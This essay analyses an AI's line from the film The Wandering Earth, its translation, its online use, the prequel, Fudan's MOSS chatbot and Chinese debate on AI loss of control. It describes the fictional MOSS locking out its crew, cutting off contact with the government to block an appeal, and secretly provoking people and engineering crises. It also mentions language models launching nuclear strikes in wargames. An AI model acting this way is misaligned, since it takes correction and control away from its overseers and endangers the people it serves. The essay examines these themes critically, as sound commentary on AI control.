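# "Keeping humanity rational is a luxury": a film AI's line and its use in China

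## The scene in the 2019 film and what the line says

"让人类永远保持理智，确实是一种奢求" is a line from *The Wandering Earth*, a Chinese science fiction film by Frant Gwo that opened on 5 February 2019, the first day of the lunar new year. It means roughly "keeping humanity rational forever is indeed too much to ask". The speaker is MOSS, the artificial intelligence that runs a space station. In the film, the Sun is ageing fast and will swallow the Earth within a century. The United Earth Government has built ten thousand fusion engines to push the planet towards another star 4.2 light years away, a voyage that will take 2,500 years. An early step, stopping the Earth's rotation, caused tsunamis that cut the population by almost half. The 3.5 billion survivors shelter in cities beneath the engines, where places are assigned by lottery.

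The Navigator station escorts the Earth at a distance of 100,000 kilometres. Officially it scouts the route, gives warnings and relays communications, but the government has also secretly approved its use to carry on human civilisation if the Earth is lost. In 2075 the Earth is swinging past Jupiter to pick up speed when a surge in Jupiter's gravity stops thousands of engines and drags the Earth off course. Gwo took his premise from a story by the novelist Liu Cixin, but the crisis is original to the film. According to van Vuren's *Wondering about the Futures of the Wandering Earth*, the Earth gets past Jupiter without technical trouble in Liu's story.

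### The confrontation in the control cabin

Moegirlpedia's *电影《流浪地球》编年史*, a chronology of the film on a Chinese fan encyclopedia, reproduces the official announcements made during the crisis. MOSS calculates that the Earth will hit Jupiter in 37 hours, 4 minutes and 12 seconds. The government counts 4,771 stopped engines and orders its rescue teams to restart them all within 36 hours, whatever the losses. MOSS puts the station's crew into hibernation to free power for the rescue. After a second wave of earthquakes, MOSS breaks off the escort flight and prepares the station to leave.

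Liu Peiqiang, a Chinese astronaut who was about to go home after seventeen years in space, breaks out of hibernation and discovers this. MOSS wakes a Russian colleague, Makarov, to stop him, but Makarov joins him instead. The two move along the outside of the hull, where the station's automatic security system kills Makarov. Liu reaches the control cabin alone and tries and fails to override the departure.

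MOSS explains that it had worked out every result 0.42 seconds after the emergency plan began, and that the government knew the rescue was bound to fail but went on organising it. In three hours the Earth will cross Jupiter's Roche limit, the distance at which Jupiter's gravity will tear it apart. MOSS then broadcasts a farewell to the whole planet. It says that a million and a half rescuers have restarted all the steering engines and 71% of the propulsion engines, but this is not enough. The station will therefore carry 300,000 frozen fertilised human eggs, 100 million crop seeds, the DNA records of known plants and animals, and a digital library of civilisation to a new world. MOSS tells people to go home and hug their parents.

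Jupiter is sucking away the Earth's air, and the oxygen will burn when mixed with Jupiter's hydrogen. Liu's son, Liu Qi, who is with a rescue team on the ground, suggests igniting the mixture with an engine's plasma jet, since the blast might push the Earth clear. MOSS doubts the plan, but Liu Peiqiang persuades the government to broadcast a call for help, and rescue teams turn their trucks round. They light the jet, but it doesn't reach the mixture.

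Liu then switches off the fire extinguishing system in the control cabin and sets the computer, MOSS, alight with vodka that Makarov had hidden on board and given him. According to TV Tropes' *Awesome / The Wandering Earth*, a fan catalogue of the film's high points, he wishes it a happy new year as he does so. *加加林时代如何带酒上太空*, a Chinese article by 石 on alcohol in space, relates the film to a real accident. In March 1961 the Soviet trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko dropped an alcohol swab on a hotplate in an oxygen-rich test chamber and died of the burns. 石 sees the burning of MOSS as a further argument for the ban on drink in space.

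With MOSS out of action, Liu flies the station into the plasma jet. The explosion kills him, ignites the gases and saves the Earth. Obieg's *Space Technology and Chinese Science Non-Fiction* gives the same order, with Liu destroying the command system before he steers into the cloud.

MOSS says the line during this confrontation, most likely as the fire takes hold, which would make it MOSS's parting remark on the man who lit it. Published accounts are vaguer. RADII's *The Wandering Earth* (2019), an English-language article from two weeks after the premiere, places it only "at a crucial point in the film". The exact timing matters less than the fact that MOSS is addressing a man who has refused its calculated answer.

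### The wording

The word usually translated as "rational" is 理智 (*lǐzhì*), an everyday term for a clear head. People who lose their 理智 have let rage or grief take over. A philosopher or an economist writing about rationality would normally use 理性 (*lǐxìng*), which covers both the faculty of reason and the theoretical idea of a rational agent. So MOSS is accusing Liu of losing his head rather than of making a bad inference.

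Two words soften the line. 永远 means "forever" or "always", so MOSS leaves room for the idea that people are rational much of the time, as they were during the decades they spent building ten thousand engines. 确实, "indeed", sounds like a concession, as if events had confirmed something MOSS already half believed.

The word translated as "luxury" is 奢求 (*shēqiú*). The first character means "extravagant" and also appears in 奢侈品 ("luxury goods"); the second means "to seek" or "to ask for". Together they mean a hope or demand beyond what anyone can fairly expect. "Keeping humanity rational is a luxury" is a useful short translation if readers take "luxury" in that sense, as more than the world can be relied on to provide, and remember that it omits "forever".

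The published English versions differ a good deal. RADII translates the line as "Never raise your hopes when asking humans to be rational." This conveys the disappointed hope in 奢求, but it turns an observation into advice and omits both "forever" and the idea of *keeping* one's head rather than having one. *Rising, Becoming, Overcoding* (De Kloet 2022), a study of nationalism in the film that takes its dialogue from the subtitled version, uses the epigraph "It is unreasonable to expect humans to stay reasonable." "Stay" is accurate, but the play on "reasonable" and "unreasonable" is an English addition, since 理智 and 奢求 have no character in common, and it shifts the meaning slightly. In English, anyone who expects humans to be reasonable, including MOSS, is now unreasonable too, while in Chinese such a person is only hoping for too much.

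Netflix viewers may know the line in yet another wording. The service plays an English dub by default but also offers subtitles, which Reactor's *Liu Cixin’s The Wandering Earth Is Now a Striking SF Film* calls slightly stilted. An English quotation is therefore a poor guide to what MOSS says, and it is better to rely on the Chinese sentence.

### Did Liu lose his head?

A simple calculation can illustrate the choice, though nobody in the film performs it. Let *p* be the chance that sacrificing the station saves the Earth, and *q* the chance that the station, if it leaves, survives alone and founds its new world. Let *s* be the value of founding that new world as a share of the value of saving everyone. If saving everyone counts as 1 and losing everything as 0, the sacrifice is worth *p* on average. Leaving gives up the Earth for certain and is worth *q* × *s*. The sacrifice is the better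 bet when *p* is greater than *q* × *s*.

In the film, the station carries 300,000 fertilised eggs and the Earth has 3.5 billion people. A generous assumption would give the station a 90% chance of making it.

| What one cares about | *s* | The sacrifice is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lives, counting each egg as one person | about 0.00009 | about 1 in 13,000 |
| Lives and the survival of civilisation, with the station worth half of everything | 0.5 | 45% |
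| Only that humanity does not die out | 1 | 90% |

Someone who counts lives should burn the computer and fly into the jet, even at odds that would look absurd in any other setting. Someone who cares only that some humans exist in 2,500 years should leave, even if the sacrifice has a four in five chance of working. Both are being rational. Liu and MOSS may differ over *s*, or over the odds. MOSS treats Liu's choice as a lapse of self-control, but it could just as well come from a disagreement about what is worth saving.

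The film's backstory suggests as much. In the chronology on Moegirlpedia, much of which comes from the production's published handbook, scientists fight for years over whether to move the planet or build ships. The planet party wins with a doctrine called the "new geocentrism", which begins as an insult and is later written into the United Nations charter. It holds that Earth is the only home humanity has. Its followers argue that habitable planets may not exist and that reaching one could take tens of thousands of years, which is an argument for a low *q*. Gwo's own sympathies lower *s* as well. In *The Wandering Earth*, an essay on the film's politics, Silk reports that Gwo contrasted Western stories, in which people in trouble want to run from the Earth, with a Chinese attachment to the home people have lived in for thousands of years. Someone who feels that way about the Earth would take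 little consolation in the survival of frozen embryos.

If we assume *p* is exactly zero, MOSS is right that leaving is the better choice, as long as the station has any chance and any worth. MOSS's forecasts are also better than the ending makes them look. It correctly said that restarting the engines would not be enough, and it doubted the plan to ignite Jupiter, where the jet did fall short. But it was wrong to claim that it had worked out *every* result. The plan that succeeded used the station itself as the last piece of fuel, and MOSS either never considered sacrificing what it had orders to preserve or gave the idea no weight.

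So Liu's success shows that the probability was not zero. It is much weaker evidence that he chose well, because reckless bets sometimes succeed. Nor does the explosion show *s*, how much a surviving station would have been worth. The film's writers also chose the outcome, and Van Vuren points out that heroes in disaster and action films almost never lose, whatever the odds. The ending therefore reflects the film's genre more than any advantage of human instinct over machine calculation.

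### Whether MOSS disobeys

Many Western critics likened MOSS to HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which turns on its crew when they plan to disconnect it. Sorg and Pearce, in *Not All Who Wander*, a review for the magazine *Locus*, thought that MOSS sounded a lot like HAL. RogerEbert.com's review of the prequel, *The Wandering Earth II* (2023), calls MOSS "HAL 9000-esque" and treats it as a threat to the project of moving the Earth. Both *2001* and the 2019 film have a crew in hibernation, a secret mission, a death outside the hull, and one surviving astronaut who has to disable the machine by hand. The plot summary in a teaching guide from Ohio State University similarly describes MOSS as something that "must be eliminated for the earth to be saved".

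That last statement is true, but it doesn't make MOSS a rebel. In van Vuren's account, the United Earth Government decides to launch the station once it believes the collision can't be prevented, and Liu is the one who rebels. English accounts call the plan Helios; in Chinese it is 火种, "fire seed" or "kindling". The announcements on Moegirlpedia are weaker evidence, since in them MOSS says only that the government has been informed. The backstory is stronger evidence. After losing the argument, the ship party proposed the station in 2041 as a reserve plan and advised giving an AI actual control so that the plan would be carried out. The United Nations secretly approved it in 2043, and MOSS was ready in 2044. Its designers wanted a machine that would leave when the time came, whatever the people on board felt.

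On this reading, the locked controls and the forced hibernation are part of the design. Makarov's death is harder to excuse, though a security system that kills an intruder on the hull may also be working as intended. The problem is the government's orders. It had publicly declared any sabotage of the journey a betrayal of humanity, even though it had privately built a machine to abandon the journey if it failed. It had given MOSS a rule for when to leave, but apparently no good way for anyone to reopen the decision when someone had a new idea three hours before the end.

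Sorg and Pearce's other comparisons fit this better than HAL does. One is the autopilot in Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), which keeps the ship's passengers away from Earth because a long-dead executive secretly ordered it to. Even HAL is a less clear case of rebellion than its reputation suggests, because in Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001* it breaks down under an instruction to hide the mission's purpose from the crew.

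Humans in this world also make cold calculations about who should survive. In Liu Cixin's story, as van Vuren describes it, when magma threatens an underground city, the authorities evacuate the young first because they are more useful to the project, and the narrator's mother dies. In the film, human planners sacrifice half the world's people before MOSS announces anything, which Caixin Global's *Sacrificing Half the World’s People Undercuts ‘The Wandering Earth’s’ Humanistic Message* (2019) objected to. MOSS applies to the whole Earth the kind of reasoning that the government had already applied to half its people. Perhaps that is why the science fiction writer Peter Watts, in *The Oxymoronic Earth* (2019), could describe the film as a blockbuster "with no villains" without mentioning MOSS.

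Taken alone, the 2019 film better supports the reading that MOSS is obedient. But it left enough doubt that a Chinese military article, titled in English *In “The Wandering Earth” Do We Encounter a Defection by MOSS?*, later discussed MOSS's possible "defection". The prequel then changed the evidence. According to Peliplat's *The Wandering Earth II*, the prequel's closing scenes present the 550 series, the line of computers to which MOSS belongs, as the cause of all the crises.

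## How the line spread in 2019 and returned with the 2023 prequel

The earliest dated use of the line outside the film is from February 2019, about two weeks after the premiere. RADII applied it to a fight over the film's rating on Douban, an influential Chinese site where users rate films and books.

### The ratings war on Douban

*The Wandering Earth* had official goodwill from early on. When reporters asked Hua Chunying, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, why Zhang Yimou's *One Second* had dropped out of the Berlin film festival, she referred them to the relevant department and suggested they watch *The Wandering Earth*. According to RADII, pride in the country's first big science fiction film easily turned into pride in the country. That seems to have drawn nationalists to the cinemas, and it provoked opponents of the government. People on both sides expressed their anger on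 Douban.

From 10 February, many users gave the film one star out of five. Some admitted they hadn't seen it, or said they just disliked Wu Jing, who plays Liu Peiqiang. The film's defenders responded with many five-star ratings. Then some serious film lovers added more one-star ratings, believing this would protect Douban's credibility as a film review site.

By 13 February the score had fallen from 8.5 out of 10 to 7.9. Chen reports in *Chinese sci-fi blockbuster The Wandering Earth attacked by trolls in one-star wars* that users posted screenshots of messages offering them 1,000 yuan, about $147, to write a bad review or cut an existing one to one star. Thousands of comments disappeared from the site, and nearly 50 users were banned.

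Douban denied that bribery was involved. According to Hu's short report for TechNode (2019), Douban said that only four users among the 500 top-rated reviews had changed their rating by more than one star, and that it excludes heavily changed ratings from the average. Douban was defending itself, but the arithmetic supports its denial. Even if all four users had gone from five stars to one and their ratings had still counted, the average of those 500 would have fallen by about 0.06 on the ten-point scale.

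New votes are a likelier cause. If the score is a plain average and each star is worth two points, one new one-star vote for every ten existing votes lowers a film's score from 8.5 to 7.9. At 7.9, defenders need almost three five-star votes to offset each one-star vote. Part of the fall may also have been ordinary, since the keenest fans tend to see a film first.

Both camps eventually criticized Douban for having no reliable way to handle any of this, and gave its app one-star ratings on Apple's App Store and the Android app markets. RADII introduces the line at this point in its account.

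### How the joke works

The people in the Douban quarrel had lost their composure, but they could still reason, and nearly everyone had a reason for what they did. The one-star voters wanted to undercut a patriotic hit, the five-star voters wanted to correct an unfair score, and the film lovers wanted to keep politics off the site. Together they produced a rating that nobody trusted, then punished the app for displaying it.

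Someone who quotes the line speaks briefly as MOSS, from outside humanity, and so can mock both sides of a political quarrel without joining either. In the film, MOSS is talking to one man about one decision, but the line refers only to "humanity", not to him or Jupiter, so it fits any argument that has got out of hand. RADII's tone is mostly mocking, with some resignation, because the person quoting MOSS is still human.

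In the film, the man MOSS has just dismissed flies the station into the jet and saves the Earth, so within minutes the audience has reason to doubt MOSS's verdict. Nothing in the Douban quarrel cast doubt on the line in the same way. Outside its scene, the line reads as simply correct, and people who quote it agree with MOSS more firmly than the film does.

The joke in the RADII article is the writer's own, not one reported from Douban users. The article is good evidence that someone who followed the Chinese internet found the line apt soon after the premiere, but not of how many Chinese users were posting it.

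The film's most popular line was a different one, also spoken by a machine. The film's giant trucks repeat an automatic safety reminder that begins 道路千万条，安全第一条. The reminder roughly means that there are millions of roads but safety comes first, and that if you drive badly your family will end up in tears. The first half is a pun on 条, a measure word for both roads and rules, so safety is both the first road and the first rule.

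RADII describes this rhyme as the first part of the film to go viral. Soon after opening day, drivers could hear it on the navigation apps Amap and QQ Map, and the ride-hailing app Didi Chuxing carried variations on it. Families driving home for the holiday saw it on LED screens beside highways around Chongqing, Suzhou and Shanghai.

The rhyme left many more traces because it gives an instruction that navigation companies and highway authorities could use at the busiest time of the year on the roads. MOSS's line is a judgement on the public, and no company gains by putting that on a screen. It is better suited to comments under other people's arguments, which journalists seldom record.

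Such comments would most likely appear on Weibo, Zhihu, Bilibili and Douban, but general web searches pick up little of what people post there, and searches for the Chinese sentence found no further dated example. The next dated use is the epigraph to de Kloet's 2022 study of nationalism, where the line suggests that nationalists, or people caught up in national feeling generally, are the irrational ones. Its tone could be wry or resigned. Two examples in three years are too few to show whether the line was a common or an occasional joke, or whether its use changed over time.

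### What the prequel changed

The prequel opened on 22 January 2023, again on the first day of the lunar new year. It is set in the years before the Earth set off and gives MOSS a new past.

In Moegirlpedia's timeline of the first film's setting, the last scientists of the defeated ship party secretly continue researching long-range spaceships and artificial intelligence under a Brazilian, Gilmar Dos Santos. In 2038 their machine, MOSS Origin, passes the Turing test, meaning it can pass for a human in conversation. MOSS might well share its makers' view that loyalty to the Earth shows a lack of courage.

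In the prequel, MOSS develops from the 550 series of quantum computers, partly through the efforts of Tu Hengyu, a computer engineer grieving for his young daughter, Yaya. He keeps a two-minute sample of her mind on the 550A. The Digital Life Project aims to upload minds, but the United Earth Government has shut it down, and its supporters attack the government's space elevator. When a solar storm damages a newer machine, the 550C, Tu offers the 550A to help develop a more powerful successor, the 550W, which he hopes will give Yaya a whole life.

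Years later the 550W interviews Liu Peiqiang for a job on the rebuilt space station. Liu's wife has cancer, and he is the only one in the family with a place in the underground cities. He wants the job so that his wife and son can get in too. The 550W presses him about his family until he loses his temper. It provokes him deliberately, as part of a stress test tailored to each candidate.

Liu's anger moves Tu to go back to his daughter's recording and try to load it into the 550W. The engines the government built on the Moon to push it away then blow up, and the Moon starts falling towards the Earth. The government decides to break up the Moon with the world's nuclear weapons and fire the Earth's engines to get clear of the debris. To coordinate the engines, it has to restart the old internet's root servers. Three hundred ageing astronauts stay on the Moon to set off the bombs by hand. Tu,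 drowning in the flooded Beijing data centre, uploads a copy of himself, and the copy and Yaya's digital self restart the server in time.

The mid-credit scene is the first to suggest a cause of the disaster other than human feeling. In it, the 550W, now calling itself MOSS, confronts Tu's digital self and claims a part in every major crisis, including some that have not happened yet. "MOSS" is "550W" turned upside down, with the W read as an M, the zero as an O, and the fives as S's. Sina Finance (2023) adds that the computer chose the name itself and that it means "little moss". In Peliplat's English wording, MOSS tells Tu that "the best way to continue human civilization is to destroy you", though it leaves open some form of digital survival under its own rule.

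According to Peliplat, the film's first and last shots are both close-ups of the red dot in a surveillance camera. They turn the screen into an eye, so MOSS seems to be watching the audience as well as the characters.

MOSS's claim extends to future crises, so it presumably includes the Jupiter emergency of the 2019 film, and this changes how the confrontation in the control cabin comes across. In 2019, MOSS seemed to be learning, with some disappointment, what sort of man Liu was. After the prequel, we know that it had known for years, because it had once deliberately provoked him over his family and watched what he did. Its word 确实 ("indeed") now sounds like an examiner confirming an expected result.

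The verdict also becomes harder to take at face value. A machine that looks for people's breaking points and then arranges disasters that press on them will see many people break, which is weak evidence of how they behave when nobody is testing them. And "forever" sets a standard that a single lapse is enough to fail. But the prequel does give MOSS some genuine evidence. Tu puts everyone at risk for two minutes of his daughter, though the same attachment then leaves behind the two digital minds that restart the server.

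The new reading has its own problems. If MOSS planned the Jupiter crisis and can see ahead in time, as the prequel hints, it is odd that Liu manages to set it on fire with a bottle of vodka. Perhaps his revolt was one more test, in which case the line is a kind of grade, given after he has done what MOSS wanted to observe. Or MOSS may be exaggerating its role, since the evidence that it caused the crises is mostly its own claim, and humans hijacked the elevator and loaded Yaya into the computer. In the prequel's glimpse of a future uprising against MOSS, the elderly diplomat Zhou Zhezhi answers it by claiming that human courage also reaches across time.

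Quoting the line online has become a darker joke since the 2023 prequel. In 2019 MOSS was a cold machine, probably following orders, but it now has plans for the people it judges, so a user who agrees with it about some foolish quarrel is siding with humanity's accuser. No dated post shows whether Chinese users felt the difference. Some fans kept restaging the old scene. A virtual-reality work from March 2024 on the platform STYLY casts the visitor as an astronaut on the Navigator station just as MOSS is about to "defect" and abandon the Earth.

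### The MOSS craze and Fudan's chatbot

MOSS became famous well beyond science fiction fans in early 2023. Redian News' *《流浪地球2》MOSS火出圈!“小苔藓”竟是打印出来的?* describes its popularity with a Chinese phrase for breaking out of one's circle, and traces the MOSS prop to Fohan, a 3D printing company in Dongguan that also made space suits for the film. Gwo boasted that his special props were as precise as finished products. That would make them tempting to copy, but sales figures for toys and replicas would be needed to show how many fans bought one.

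On 20 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai led by the computer scientist Qiu Xipeng opened a chatbot called MOSS to the public. Qiu explains in *复旦团队发布MOSS模型，研究成果将开源* (2023), an article in the university's own newspaper, that academics like to name their models after characters from film and television. His team wanted a Chinese character. The prequel was filling cinemas while they worked, and they were all fans, so they chose the name as a homage.

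The model is probably older than the name. According to the same article, the team's most exciting day came three days before the prequel opened. Sun Tianxiang, the lead developer, typed a question in Chinese, and the model answered correctly in English, although less than 0.1% of its training data was Chinese and nobody had taught it to translate. Qiu was too excited to sleep that night.

Arab News' *China Fudan University team apologises after ChatGPT-style platform crashes hours after launch* (2023) reports that the release announcement drew tens of millions of hits on Weibo. The site crashed within hours. The developers had planned for far fewer people. Their release page, MOSS (2023), offers invitation codes to some tens of thousands of users. By the next day they had closed the site to the public and apologised, calling the chatbot "still a very immature model" and saying they were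 short of both computers and engineering experience.

It is hard to tell how much of the rush was due to the name and how much to the excitement over ChatGPT. Qiu attributed it to relief that a Chinese team could build such a chatbot at all, after so much talk of how far behind the country was. Sina Finance gives the shared name as a reason for the attention. According to Xu and Wang, in *ChatGPT-like chatbot by Fudan team triggers frenzy*, some people dismissed the name as clickbait. But fans of the prequel emailed the team, urging them to keep going and really build it.

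The chatbot, named after the film's MOSS to honour Chinese cinema, had 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Fudan University's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023) puts ChatGPT's count at 175 billion. The chatbot worked better in English than in Chinese. Its makers had trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless, unlike the MOSS in the mid-credit scene, but they warned that users could sometimes still get it to give harmful answers.

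Published accounts of the launch don't mention anyone quoting the line to the chatbot, and few people got access before the crash. In the closest exchange on record, from Xu and Wang's report, the chatbot was asked whether AI would replace humans. It answered that AI would help them with some of their work but would not replace them entirely.

If a fan did type the line in, it may have ended up in the training data. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report in *MOSS* (2024) that they collected 100,000 prompts from the public through the website. They then generated about 1.1 million artificial conversations to match what people were asking for, and trained the next version on them. Any users who came because of the film therefore helped to shape the model. Sun said at the time that the quality of users' feedback varied.

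The team released the code, data and models on 21 April, about three weeks later than planned. The film also appears in AlphaNeural's example for *moss-base-7b*, a model from the same laboratory. Given the prompt "The director of The Wandering Earth is", the model correctly supplies Gwo's name, then produces rambling text in the style of an entertainment blog. The text mixes the casts of the two films and gives the film's box office as more than 5 billion yuan, which neither film has earned.

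Fudan University kept using the name MOSS, as well as a similar one. *研发AI大模型，助力视障者“看见”世界* (2024) introduces the university's image-interpreting model MouSi, whose Chinese name sounds like MOSS and begins with a character meaning "eye". An app that runs on MouSi uses a small camera to describe the street to blind people, a gentler use of machine vision than the prequel's. The group's speech software still carried the MOSS name in 2026. *MOSS-TTSD* (2026), a paper on generating spoken dialogue, cites *MOSS-TTS*, a technical report co-written by Qiu.

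### The third film

Gwo is finishing a third film in two parts. 中国电影报道's *沈腾杨紫琼加盟流浪地球3定档2027春节档* (2026) reported in October that part one would open over the 2027 lunar new year and that new publicity material was coming. Part one opens on 6 February, the first day of the new year. By 6 December, according to 都市现场's *《流浪地球3》想看人数突破40万* (2026), 400,696 people had marked it on the ticketing service Taopiaopiao as a film they wanted to see. Expectations are high because the first film took more than 4.6 billion yuan and the prequel took 4.03 billion in its first run.

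Neither announcement mentions MOSS. The synopsis the producers filed with the China Film Administration keeps the old premise, with the Earth on its dangerous journey and a younger generation stepping forward to save it. The cast list gives more reason to think MOSS may return. Shen Teng, Michelle Yeoh and Christoph Waltz are new, but Wu Jing and Andy Lau are returning even though their characters are dead. Lau plays Tu Hengyu, who existed only as a digital copy when he was last seen, talking with MOSS.

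## MOSS and the line in Chinese discussion of AI risk

"Keeping humanity rational is a luxury" can suggest that if people can't be relied on to stay rational, perhaps a machine that always does should make the big decisions. Writers on AI risk could therefore quote the line to warn against that idea or to entertain it. Yet web searches found no dated Chinese text on AI risk from 2023 to 2026 that quotes it. This is only weak evidence that such texts are rare, because the searches reach little of Chinese social media.

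MOSS itself appears more often, though usually in writing about something else. In *Something about the Moon and the Earth in the movie*, an explainer for the state broadcaster CGTN, Yu (2023) briefly mentions that MOSS destroyed the engines on the Moon, then explains the physics of the Roche limit. In *解构《流浪地球2》的意识形态密码*, Deng (2023) reads the film as a story about the United States and China, in which an American-led plan loses to a Chinese-led one, and treats the 550W and digital life as a hidden thread in that story.

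### What counts as losing control

The clearest exception is the military article mentioned earlier, *In “The Wandering Earth” Do We Encounter a Defection by MOSS?* Its subtitle, in English translation, adds that AI is advancing rapidly and that "intelligent command and control systems need early warning of rebellion". So at least one writer on military command used MOSS to introduce the danger of a machine turning on its commanders. The article's author, outlet and date have not been traced, and the title alone doesn't show whether the article concludes that MOSS defects.

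An early warning of rebellion would help only if AI goes wrong by rebelling. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, says that Chinese literature had no established definition of "loss of control" for AI. It distinguishes two senses of the term: a system may stop working according to its rules or people's wishes, or people may lose the ability to steer and manage it.

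If MOSS is following secret orders in the 2019 film, it is out of control mainly in the second sense. It follows its rules, but the people on board can't steer it. In the prequel's mid-credit scene, MOSS is out of control in both senses. A check for disobedience alone would catch the later version but not the earlier one, even though the earlier one locks Liu Peiqiang out.

### The case for letting the machine decide

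The line supplies only one premise of the argument for machine rule, that people are sometimes irrational. The argument also depends on a single lapse being disastrous and on the machine lapsing less often than people do.

The line gets much of its force from the word "forever". Suppose the Earth meets one crisis a decade on its 2,500-year voyage, and each time there is a 1% chance that people panic and make a fatal mistake. Their chance of surviving all 250 crises is 0.99^250, or about 8%. With a machine that has a 0.1% chance of fatal error in each crisis, the chance is 0.999^250, or about 78%. These figures are invented, but small risks do add up over a long period, and anyone who accepts figures like these needs a good reason to leave people in charge.

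*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published in the Chinese army's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, discusses a version of this argument. Both authors work at China's National Defense University, and Hu designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans in every area. The article starts from the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that wars happen because one side misjudges the other's strength or will. Some scholars conclude that if AGI misjudges less, there should be fewer wars.

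Rong and Hu accept that AGI would make fewer errors than people in practical intelligence work, but they doubt that peace would follow. Leaders with excellent intelligence may become overconfident and gamble. If AGI also favours the attacker, each side will know that striking first is the best defence. Better individual judgements could therefore produce a more dangerous world. They also cite wargaming research at Cornell University in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral posture.

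The voyage calculation is also flawed, because it treats every human mistake as final. If other people catch nine out of ten mistakes in time, the human rate of fatal error falls to 0.1% and the machine's advantage disappears. But nobody can catch the mistakes of a machine that has locked everyone else out. Its mistakes may not be independent, because if it has the wrong goal, it will have that goal in all 250 crises.

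### Whose idea of the whole?

Even a machine that rarely erred would need a standard for what counts as an error. Xu Yingjin (2022), in *阐释的偏差*, argues that science fiction films hide this problem. Xu is a philosopher at Fudan University, where computer scientists released the MOSS chatbot six months later. He doesn't mention the film AI MOSS, and his examples are the Red Queen in the *Resident Evil* films, which kills crowds of innocent people for the company it serves, and VIKI in *I, Robot*, which concludes that some humans must die so that humanity as a whole can do better.

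Xu argues that calculating better than people doesn't make a computer better at understanding the whole situation, though it seems to in films like these. To work out how a missile will fly through different kinds of air, a computer first needs a theory of aerodynamics, which took scientists a long time to develop. Somebody then has to choose the parameters before the computer can do the arithmetic.

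People haven't agreed on which ethical theory is right, so a machine has no shared human answer to adopt for moral problems. Xu's example is the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Any stable answer depends on first choosing an ethical theory, such as one that counts consequences or one that puts duties first.

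VIKI's plan illustrates what a crude framework leaves out. As Xu reconstructs it, VIKI divides the world's resources by the number of people and finds that there isn't enough for everyone. This treats people purely as consumers, although their work also adds to those resources. It also ignores the fact that ageing populations shrink, and that people belong to countries, communities and families. Once those ties are counted, the machine has to choose between groups whose interests conflict. Xu expects that to inflame quarrels among people, whereas the films show a war between people and machines.

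MOSS's decision at Jupiter has the same gap, since no measurement can establish how much the station is worth compared with the Earth. A promise to serve humanity as a whole would not settle the matter either. The prequel offers a shared future for all mankind, which Deng sees as a modern version of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", a Confucian world order with China at the centre.

The lack of an agreed ethics, which Xu points to, doesn't show that people would choose better than a machine. People face the same disagreement and have to decide anyway, and a machine might at least apply one theory consistently. But without agreement, somebody has to settle the dispute by a vote, a bargain or force, and skill at calculation gives a machine no right to do that.

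Xu goes too far in claiming that AI can't exceed the limits of human wisdom. His own article describes AlphaGo, the program that beat the go champions Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017. Go has a clear definition of winning, as he points out, so a program can outplay every human without anyone having to agree on ethics.

Xu also doubted that existing methods could produce software that talked as freely as the operating system in the film *Her*. ChatGPT came out three months after the article, and fluent conversation with a machine is now ordinary. His point about values doesn't depend on that doubt, because a fluent machine can generate a persuasive defence of its choice of ethical theory even when there is no agreed basis for the choice.

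### Why people hand the decision over

Even if calculation can't settle such disputes, the people in the films give a computer a great deal of power over them. *Governing Survival, Managing Excess* (Wang, 2026) attributes this partly to the way they already govern themselves. Officials let an astronaut's child and one guardian skip the lottery for places underground, which makes keeping a family together a reward for useful work.

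In its interview with Liu, the 550W forbids metaphor and hints and insists on explicit answers. It tells him that his "optimal choice" is to abandon his dying wife and make his father-in-law his son's guardian. Liu tries to throw a chair but finds it bolted to the floor, which suggests that whoever furnished the room expected candidates to lose control. For Wang, the chair marks the gap between a procedure that treats family as a variable and a man who refuses to do so.

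Wang argues that this order repeatedly depends on acts it can't approve in advance. The authorities imprison Tu Hengyu for loading his daughter into the 550W, then bring him back when they need his skills. Restarting the internet requires a password of 30,000 random numbers, which only the forbidden digital child can memorise. At Jupiter, in Wang's account, Liu destroys MOSS mainly to restore contact with the United Earth Government, which MOSS had cut off to block his appeal. Once he gets through, the government hesitates, then approves his plan as a choice of "hope".

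The broken contact is directly relevant to AI risk because a machine that cuts off contact with its superiors also stops them from changing its orders. It can start out perfectly obedient and still end up beyond correction. Wang's pattern is weaker as evidence that emotion leads to good decisions, since a real rescue service that relied on disobedience would soon cause disasters.

A Marxist reading of the prequel puts more of the blame on the people. In this view, they turn to a supercomputer, as they turn to a god, because they want something above them all to settle the quarrels that might otherwise destroy them. The 550 series' automated construction helps build 5,321 engines in fourteen years, so people don't have to work out how to organise billions of workers themselves. MOSS then learns that people cooperate only against an outside danger, and keeps supplying dangers.

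The reading becomes speculative when it suggests that MOSS may have invented even the dying Sun. Much of the case that MOSS secretly directs events rests on the prequel's captions, which announce future disasters as certainties but could simply be the director's narration. The comparison with a god doesn't depend on these claims. It helps explain why machine rule might appeal even to people who see the gap in the argument for it, since a ruler nobody can overrule can end a dispute whether or not its decision is right. Rong and Hu raise a similar worry without mentioning a film, asking whether people might come to worship AGI as a new "deity".

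### Keeping people in charge

Rong and Hu start from a premise close to MOSS's but reach the opposite conclusion. They write that people may misuse AI "in moments of passion or impulse", so it must remain under human control. This argument makes more sense if control means an institution that can restrain whoever is angry, since the people in control have the same passions. They add that AI will never be wholly free of bias because humans train it. Some human failings would therefore remain even if AI made the decision.

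Neither author expects control to be easy. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. They also think control has a military drawback, because intelligent weapons deter an enemy much less if commanders keep the authority to fire.

China's Defence Ministry takes the same side and leaves fewer questions open. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked its spokesman Jiang Bin about reports that the US military was demanding unrestricted use of American companies' AI. In his reply, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (2026), Jiang warned that giving algorithms power over life and death would weaken ethical restraint and accountability in war, and that people could lose control of the technology. He said that humans must stay in charge of military AI. Only the English version adds that all relevant weapon systems must be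 under human control.

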